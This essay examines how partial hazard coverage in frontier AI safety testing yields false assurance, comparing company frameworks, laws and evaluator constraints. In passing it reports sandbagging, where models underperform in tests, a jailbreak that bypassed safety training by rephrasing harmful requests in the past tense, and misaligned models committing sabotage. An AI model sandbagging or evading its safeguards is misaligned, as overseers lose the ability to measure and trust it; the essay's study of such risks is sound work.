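# False assurance from partial hazard coverage in frontier AI safety testing

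## What a clean test result is and when it misleads

Frontier AI safety testing examines the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before their developers release them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model (one that can write, program, answer questions and operate software) that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI of its day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term in roughly this way. Testers check whether such a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. No tester checks for every harm, so a pass covers only the hazards that somebody chose to examine, but people can easily mistake it for a verdict on the whole model.

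### Who tests, and what depends on it

Developers test their own models, and some also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Outside laboratories run their own evaluations on early versions of a model, reviewers check the company's methods and its reading of the evidence, and subject specialists try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helped. For GPT-5, outside teams tested long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they write for confidentiality and accuracy before they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results.

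Governments also test models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the subjects of its first two years of testing. But the institute cannot require companies to provide their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the public and company assessments differ. Politics can also interrupt this cooperation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models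 with the British institute before release, then reversed the decision.

Test results feed into decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, and who gets access in what form. Bengio and colleagues write that highly consequential decisions by companies and governments about releases "partially rely" on such tests. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out, from their testing before release, that a new model would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Many large developers have published safety frameworks that tie extra precautions to a threshold of ability, so a clean result, meaning one below the threshold, allows a developer to do without those precautions.

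A test result matters most when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, the files that anyone can then download and run, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For the launch of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders only to review this work, because few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the equipment and skills to repeat it.

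### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A tester might ask the model to find the one mistake planted in a short program. A test of behaviour, or propensity evaluation, measures what the model tends to do. The tester could ask for a summary of an attached letter, attach nothing, and count how often the model says the letter is missing and how often it makes up a summary. The model is able to give the honest answer, and the test measures how often it does. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold. The tester might tell the model to keep the word "marmalade" secret, then have a team spend an afternoon trying to get the model to reveal it.

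Passing one of these tests is poor evidence that a model would pass another. A model whose safeguards hold may still have the dangerous ability, and anyone who gets around the safeguards can use it. For this reason, OpenAI gave the outside biology and cybersecurity teams versions of its models with and without the safeguards.

Another kind of test, the uplift study, measures the extra help that a model gives people compared with other sources, such as web search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It deals mainly with capability evaluations that a computer can grade, and expressly excludes safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with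 tools by themselves. The institutes ask evaluators to define what their own tests measure and acknowledge what they exclude, because that definition limits the claims that anyone can make from the results.

For any test, the evaluator needs to set a threshold for concern, and a result below it is clean. Suppose the evaluator gives the model 50 faulty programs and sets the threshold at 25 repairs, and the model repairs 11. This result is clean, but only for those 50 programs and that threshold. Whether a score of 11 is weak or worrying depends on how well people do on the same programs, which is why the institutes recommend a human baseline.

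### Coverage at three levels

Coverage is the share of the relevant hazards, actors, routes and conditions of use that the tests examine. A test's tested slice is the part of the hazard space it examines. Coverage can have gaps at three levels, each inside the one before.

The broadest limit on a test's coverage is the choice of hazards. A hazard domain is a broad source of possible harm, such as biological weapons, and a subdomain is a narrower part of it, such as bacterial agents. A developer that tests only for biological weapons and hacking has no result on fraud.

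A threat model specifies who could use an AI model to cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. One hazard can involve several threat models, because different people can do harm in different ways. For example, an AI model may be useless to a novice who needs guidance at every step but valuable to a specialist who needs one hard problem solved. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) similarly distinguishes between typical users, specialised power users and malicious users. It asks evaluators to give enough detail about the context of a test for readers to judge how far the result applies to other contexts.

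Even for one actor on one route, the result depends on whether the model has web search and software tools, whether the task lasts a minute or a week, and whether the tester asks once or, as a determined person would, in hundreds of different ways. It also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or training, to bring out a model's full ability. Testers can rewrite instructions, let the model reason for longer, allow more attempts or switch the safeguards off, and each choice can change the score. Small changes sometimes have large effects. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

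Suppose an evaluator testing a model considers three hazards, two kinds of actor and three conditions of use. These combine into 18 cells, and a dash marks each untested cell.

| Hazard | Actor | Questions only | With search and software tools | With tools, over several days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Novice | Clean | Clean | – |
| Biological weapons | Specialist | – | – | – |
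| Cyberattack | Novice | – | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Specialist | Clean | Clean | – |
| Fraud | Novice | – | – | – |
| Fraud | Specialist | – | – | – |

The evaluator can truthfully announce that the model passed every test. It can also truthfully state the coverage in three ways: two of three hazards (67%), two of six hazard-actor pairs (33%), or four of 18 cells (22%). A reader who sees only the 67% figure will think the testing was much broader than it was.

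The 22% measures the share of cells tested, not the share of risk the tests have excluded. It gives every cell equal weight, but the cells are unlikely to be equally dangerous. The last column, where the user has tools and several days, is untested and may well hold more danger than the other two combined. The figure also depends on the grid. If the evaluator adds a fourth hazard with the same actors and conditions, coverage falls to four cells in 24, or 17%, even though the tests are the same. A hazard that nobody thought of has no row, so it cannot lower the figure.

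The meaning of a clean result also depends on when the test was run. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns of risks that now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before release comes late for those risks, because the developer may already be using the model internally.

### False assurance and two other errors

False assurance is confidence in a model's safety that goes beyond what the tests support. It can arise even when all four entries in the grid are correct, if someone concludes from them that the model is safe. Concluding only that it is safe "in biology" also goes too far, because the evaluator looked only at novices and short tasks in that field.

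Two other errors can lead to the same bad release, and they need different remedies. First, a test can be wrong about the slice it covers: the model could help the novice, and the test missed it. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a dangerous ability that is present. Weak elicitation lowers sensitivity, and so does sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere, as researchers have seen in experiments. The remedy is a better test of the same slice. Second, the test can be right, but the people in charge can ignore it and release the model without the safeguards that the result warranted. In that case, somebody needs the power to act on the result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

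Whether a test is faulty or just narrow depends partly on how the evaluator words the result. An evaluator might try one prompt, give the model no tools, and report that the model cannot do the task. If better prompts would have drawn out the ability, that report is false. It would be true to report that the model did not do the task with one prompt and no tools, and this would mislead only if a reader ignored those conditions.

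Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in real use, and they give three limitations of current tests. First, many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, fail to measure the ability their makers intended. This is an error within the area the tests cover, while the other two limitations are largely matters of coverage. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, because people will use it for so many purposes. Bengio and colleagues also discuss red-teaming,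 in which a group of people hunts for a model's weaknesses as an adversary would, and write that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or money.

A larger test of the same kind does not widen the coverage either. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That is the range to expect if someone repeats the test with similar questions. With 10,000 such questions, the interval would shrink to less than one percentage point either side of the score, but the test would still fill only one cell and provide no data on the neighbouring ones.

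False assurance can build up over several steps, even when everyone is honest and every test is done properly. Someone lists the hazards that count. An evaluator with limited time and money tests some of them first and leaves the rest for later, and some are never tested. If the results are clean, people draw conclusions about the untested hazards too, which is reasonable only if dangerous abilities tend to occur together. The evaluator then writes up the results in a summary that omits the limits of the testing. The developer uses them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the safety case treats the original list of hazards as complete, the decision based on it won't account for any hazard the list left out.

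## How hazards get onto the list of things to test

Before any testing begins, each large developer lists the abilities it considers most dangerous and sets a threshold for each. It then builds or borrows tests to measure how close a model is to those thresholds. A hazard missing from the list has no threshold, so no test result on it obliges the developer to act.

The developers draw up these lists themselves. OpenAI's staff carry out a "holistic risk assessment" under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They may consult academics, industry bodies and the US government, and an internal group of leaders approves the threat models. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Google bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on its own catalogues of risks, its staff's expertise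 and outside research.

### What the three companies track

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025, and in May 2026 still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these abilities for every release the framework covers, and requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. The framework also has five research categories, including sandbagging and nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI promises only to develop threat models and tests.

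In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI split up the old category of model autonomy. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the rest, such as a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources, to research categories. It also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category and dropped persuasion.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its policy more often, most recently to version 3.4 in July 2026. That version has four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third covers systems that are misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions, and have enough access to commit serious sabotage. The last covers automating research in fields such as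 energy, robotics, weapons and AI.

This list has also lost entries. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded self-replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more evaluation. Its 2025 policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which its current thresholds omit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in 2025. Its paper *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists cyber operations among the threat models in Anthropic's 2025 version, but the current version has no cyber threshold.

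That omission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposed rules for AI developers, which list offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the core threat models, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic can still test a model's hacking ability without a threshold, but no score would trigger a response under this policy.

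Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment. For each domain, Google traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. The latest version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, so far only for the weapons domain and for misalignment.

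| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | – | Critical and tracked levels |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | – | Critical level |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | – | Critical level (exploratory) |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
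| Misaligned behaviour | Research only | Threshold | Tracked level |

The lists overlap partly because companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threat models across the twelve policies. The companies may therefore all have left out the same hazard, which makes clean results from several of them weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

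### What each entry rule shuts out

OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A real danger that fails any one of these five criteria is left off the list.

A hazard counts as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm. This excludes hazards whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet. OpenAI kept long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a research category because the threat models were not mature enough.

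OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold would exclude an attack that killed 300 people and a fraud that cost ten million people $1,000 each, a total of $10 billion.

A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. This definition can include an old crime that AI makes much cheaper. But an evaluator who reads it strictly will leave out ordinary fraud and harassment, because criminals already committed both in 2021.

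The last criterion admits harms that people feel immediately or cannot feasibly remedy, so slow harms are less likely to qualify. If people gradually hand their decisions over to AI systems, the harm may not happen on any single day, and at each stage someone could in principle still reverse it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk, alongside environmental and geopolitical risks. OpenAI has no tracked category for any of these three.

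Because a hazard has to meet all five criteria, a small error rate in each can exclude many serious hazards. Suppose each criterion wrongly excludes one serious hazard in ten, independently of the others. Then only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of serious hazards get onto the list, and 41% are missed. In practice the criteria overlap (a slow harm is often also hard to measure), which would make the loss smaller.

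Anthropic's approach is looser. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company prioritised sabotage because the impact could be nearly as large as that of its top risks, because it was at least plausible, and because early work on it would prepare the company for later problems. The report covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Choosing risks by salience is questionable because it favours hazards that people are already discussing.

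### Hazards that nobody can measure

OpenAI considers a hazard measurable if it can construct or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Requiring hazards to be measurable makes sense because, without a test, nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company would have to argue the question again at every release. But we can infer very little about the size of a danger from the lack of a test for it. The rule also gives the developer some control over its own obligations, since a hazard may stay unmeasurable because nobody pays to develop a test.

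OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear weapons show how a hazard's risk can get mixed up with the difficulty of testing for it. Some reasons bear on the risk itself, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Another is that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the matter "outside a classified context". Secrecy makes a weapon harder to build, but it also stops OpenAI from finding out how much its model would help. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and checks that they do, but those checks test the safeguard rather than the underlying ability.

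Other companies reason the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developer Cohere rejects nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks on the grounds that studies of them lack mature methods and clear threat models.

A company can also keep a hazard on its list without having a good test for it. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If Anthropic required a working test for every hazard on its list, it could have dropped this one just as models became too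 capable for the tests to measure. It seems better to keep the hazard on the list and require the company to rely on judgement and disclose that it is doing so.

Anthropic's threshold covers research in several fields, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". The more substantial reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

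### Persuasion and manipulation

The companies differ most visibly on whether a model might be dangerously persuasive. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the category did not fit its criteria, but it didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. The lack of a test is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had promised suites of evaluations for its tracked categories, including persuasion, in the first version of its framework. It now relies on rules against political campaigning with its products and on investigations of users who run influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

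Five months later, Google did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The addition covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed a new suite of evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google labels the threshold exploratory and concedes that manipulation does harm more slowly than other hazards and that society has some defences against it. Under OpenAI's last criterion, slowness counts against tracking a hazard at all, whereas Google uses it only to argue against the most expensive security measures.

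In METR's comparison of twelve companies, only two, Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA, named persuasion or manipulation as a threat model.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring over tests before release is partly justified, because an influence campaign may involve hundreds of accounts and real audiences, and a laboratory test captures little of that. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how people use them.

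### The hazards that laws name

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks as a minimum: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search in a structured way for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about the model and past incidents.

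The Code, as quoted by METR, then requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under the Code, developers identify a risk first and then find a way to measure it, whereas OpenAI asks whether it can measure a hazard before deciding to track it.

The Code helped bring manipulation back onto a list at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers all four risks named in the Code. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it repeats that monitoring after release may be the best approach. This appears to fall short of the Code's wording, although the public document only summarises the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code. The company also describes a broad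 process for identifying risks, but the document's categories are the same four that the Code names.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

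SB 53's thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars, so it covers smaller incidents, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. It leaves out manipulation, and the words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up over many small events. Its cyberattack provision applies to a model that acts largely alone, so it does not clearly cover a criminal who directs every step and uses the model as an assistant.

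Because of these laws, a company may have two lists of hazards. OpenAI's two frameworks differ on manipulation and on how much harm counts as severe, and Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. When a company announces that a model stayed below every threshold, a reader needs to know which document the thresholds come from.

### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

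All these lists start from harms that people already worry about. Another approach is to start from the AI system and work out what harm it could do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows from methods that engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight. In the first step, called aspect-oriented hazard analysis, the assessor goes through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what it has access to and can act on), and asks how each could cause harm. The assessor then traces pathways forwards from an aspect to its effects on society and backwards from a harm to the aspects that could cause it.

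Suppose a model can imitate voices, knows how banks verify their customers, and can make phone calls. An assessor who considered these three aspects together would probably think of bank fraud by telephone, which a list of weapons would never lead them to. But this method takes a lot of work. With 20 capabilities, 15 fields of knowledge and 10 affordances, there are 3,000 combinations of one from each group, and the assessor has to decide which deserve a closer look. The taxonomy is also a list, so the assessor will miss every hazard that depends on an aspect it leaves out.

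Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, reach and linearity. An assessor can use these dimensions to look for gaps in an existing list of hazards. For example, if every biological hazard on the list involves someone who means to cause harm, the assessor can vary the intent and might then consider laboratory accidents.

Open-ended red-teaming relies on people more than on taxonomies to find hazards. The organiser gives people from varied backgrounds access to the model and asks them to report anything dangerous they find, whereas ordinary red-teamers usually get a target, such as making the model explain how to produce a toxin. The results depend on who takes part and how long they have, and a harm that takes months or thousands of users to emerge won't show up in a week of probing.

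Comparing the findings of two separate teams can give a rough estimate of how many hazards remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards there are, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. For hazards, the estimate is likely to be too low, because different teams often overlook the same ones.

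Few companies commit to any such search. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on the criterion for justifying the risks they exclude. OpenAI received credit for publishing its criteria for choosing risk categories, but it had not explained why the excluded categories did not meet them.

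The companies scored lower on searching for unknown risks, with all twelve between 0 and 10%. A score of 0 means that the framework never mentions the subject, and 10% means that it barely does. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA suggested that it might test for emerging ones, but none described a process designed to find them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, made a continuing search for "unknown unknowns" one of its five elements. Version 2 does not include this search among its four elements, though OpenAI does promise to review its categories periodically.

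These scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, and their practice may be better. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it here. The assessors also scored Anthropic's 2025 policy and an earlier version of Google's. In version 3.1, Google commits to keep assessing whether severe risks could arise in other domains, but it still doesn't explain how it would find a hazard that nobody has described. G42 scored near the top, but SaferAI helped write its framework.

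### The case for a short list

Companies have reasons for keeping their lists short. OpenAI argues that only a limited number of abilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that a high bar ensures the worst risks get enough attention. Testing capacity is also limited. Anthropic once required a full round of evaluations every three months, and found that teams spent their time running tests when they could have been improving them. Adding hazards without adding staff would make each test shallower, so the tests could reveal less overall.

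A short list also makes it easier to set thresholds that bind the company. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay would be harder to explain if cybersecurity were one of fifty loosely defined concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they handle lesser harms through usage policies and other safety work.

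These are good arguments for having few thresholds, but they don't justify keeping quiet about other hazards. A company could test three hazards thoroughly and still publish a longer list of those it considered, with a sentence on why it left out each of the others and what would change that decision. This would take little work, and outsiders could then challenge the exclusions.

The need is greatest where a developer uses the short list to judge the whole model. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. But the levels cover four domains, so this conclusion depends on Google's judgement that no other domain matters.

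## How evaluators choose what to test first

Evaluators rarely have the money, staff or time to test for every hazard at once, so they have to choose which to test first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the usual advice, from the international standard ISO 31000, to rank risks by their impact, weighted by likelihood, and spend in proportion to the expected harm. Evaluators also need to consider the tests themselves, because the test for a serious risk may be expensive, unreliable or impossible to run.

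| Ground | A hazard goes earlier if |
|---|---|
| Severity | the harm would be very large or irreversible |
| Likelihood | the model may well have the ability, and someone would use it |
| Expected uplift | people could not get the same help from a web search |
| Capable actors | many people could do the harm with the model's help |
| Cost | the test needs little staff time and computing |
| Experts | specialists are available to write and mark the test |
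| Secrecy | the evaluator may lawfully see and use the material |
| Existing tests | somebody has already written suitable questions or tasks |

Severity, likelihood, uplift and the number of actors determine how dangerous a hazard is, and the other four grounds determine how easy it is to test for. Both matter, since a cheap test that works is a better use of money than an expensive one that doesn't. But evaluators usually know the practical facts far better than the danger. They can look up the price of computing time but can only guess the chance of a pandemic. When the two conflict, evaluators can easily favor the practical grounds. A team with bacteriologists and no virologists will probably begin with bacteria, even if viruses are more dangerous.

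### What experts consider most severe

Saeri and colleagues made one of the few attempts to compare AI risks with each other. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. The 24 risks came from a catalogue that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

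For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, told them to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. These five risks came top on the assumption that nobody takes new precautions:

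| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the exact order means little. The order also depends on the measure. If hazards were ranked by the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe, AI misalignment, at about 17%, would rank above false information.

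Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, also got low ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant, because their severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems. For all 24 risks, including those ranked lowest, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions.

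These percentages may be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. This would also distort the ranking if some fields attract more worried people than others.

An evaluator could not simply work down this ranking. No test of a model can measure a race between AI companies or the concentration of power, which ranked second and fourth. The top category, dangerous capabilities, includes deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons development and AI research, so it covers most of what developers already test for. Another category combines weapons and cyberattacks, so evaluators can't use the survey to decide whether to test biology or hacking first. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce, and they acknowledge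 that their ranking reflects perceived danger, not an analysis of costs and benefits.

### Novices or specialists

For each hazard, the evaluator must also decide whose misuse to test for. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this decision implicit or make it inconsistently. Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an adversary by six attributes, each with several tiers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

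Zhang wants evaluators to write down the adversary's profile before they test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, an evaluator who found that a model helped specialists but not novices could decide afterwards that novices had been the real concern. A written profile also makes it easier to see which adversaries haven't been tested for. Six attributes with just three tiers each would give 729 possible adversaries, and an evaluator can test for only a handful.

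The broadest choice is whether to test first how much a model helps novices or how much it helps specialists. There are far more novices, but each is much less likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices would each attempt an attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. This adds 0.9 expected successful attacks. If the same model raises the chance for each of ten specialist groups from 10% to 15%, it adds 0.5. On these figures, evaluators should test help to novices first, unless a successful specialist attack would do more than 1.8 times as much damage as a successful novice attack.

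The danger from novices is also hard to measure directly. In this example, only one in 1,000 succeeds even with the model's help, so a trial with 100 novices would probably have no successes. The evaluator would have to test them on intermediate steps, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment, and then judge how much those steps matter.

The type of test partly determines which actors the result applies to. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) distinguishes four types of actor, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. It draws on expert opinion that help with troubleshooting laboratory work would give novices significant uplift, whereas expert-level scientific knowledge would mainly help people who already have training. If so, a quiz on advanced biology is better evidence of how much a model would help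 specialists than of how much it would help novices.

Evaluators who first test for misuse by novices eventually need to test for misuse by specialists. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers of open-weight models need to consider both novices and specialists before release. Anyone who downloads such a model can train away its safeguards and take as long as they like, so a test that gives the adversary one afternoon is a poor guide to what a patient group could do.

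### Tests that already exist

Shanghai AI Lab reported in July 2025 on tests of 18 models from several companies in seven areas of risk. It put biology ahead of chemistry on grounds of danger, citing the cost-effectiveness, concealability and virulence of biological weapons and their capacity to disrupt society. Within biology, however, it chose what to test largely based on which tests were available.

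The laboratory examined two abilities for which public benchmarks existed: expert-level scientific knowledge and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It set aside three others, explaining that they had no standardised benchmarks:

- carrying out biological research autonomously;
- working with specialised biological software tools;
- general biological foundation models, which could bring many biological abilities together in one accessible system.

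The laboratory itself says these three abilities could give attackers "qualitatively different levels of uplift". They may well be more dangerous than the abilities it tested.

Some of the available tests had become too easy. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, human experts scored 60.5% and every model scored more than 70%. High scores are also hard to interpret. Shanghai AI Lab cites earlier research in which GPT-4 answered 60 to 75% of the WMDP questions correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. The lab had no access to more hazardous private datasets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Keeping such material private is sensible, but it means some evaluators have to rely on easier public questions.

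The laboratory left malware generation and advanced social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) out of its hacking tests for lack of time and resources. The report's summary says that no model crossed the "yellow line", its early-warning threshold, for cyber offence, but the two omissions appear only in a paragraph on limitations at the end of the cyber section. Someone who reads only the summary could easily assume that the result covers all kinds of hacking. The summary is more careful about biology and chemistry, saying that most models may already be in the yellow zone.

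Evaluators who postpone a test may not return to it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory, published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* seven months later. They updated five of the seven areas and added 17 complex scenarios to a hacking benchmark that the laboratory had already used, but they added no tests for biology, chemistry or collusion between AI agents. Newer models that they tested in other areas, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, therefore have no biological score in either edition.

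Liu and colleagues cite the models' progress in reasoning and coding and the spread of agents among their reasons for the update. These are good reasons to test self-replication and hacking again, but they apply just as well to autonomous biological research, which the first edition had set aside.

### Time, access and money

Outside testers have even less freedom to choose, because they depend on the developer for access to the model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection and soon reach their usage caps.

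Suppose a tester has 200 hacking tasks, wants the model to attempt each one ten times, and expects each attempt to take two hours. That is 4,000 hours of running time, or just over eight days if the connection allows 20 attempts at once. With only three days, the tester has time for 720 attempts, enough to run every task three times or 72 of them ten times. Running each task fewer times makes the tester more likely to miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally, while dropping tasks reduces coverage. The tester could also switch to shorter tasks, but that would leave out the long operations that may matter most.

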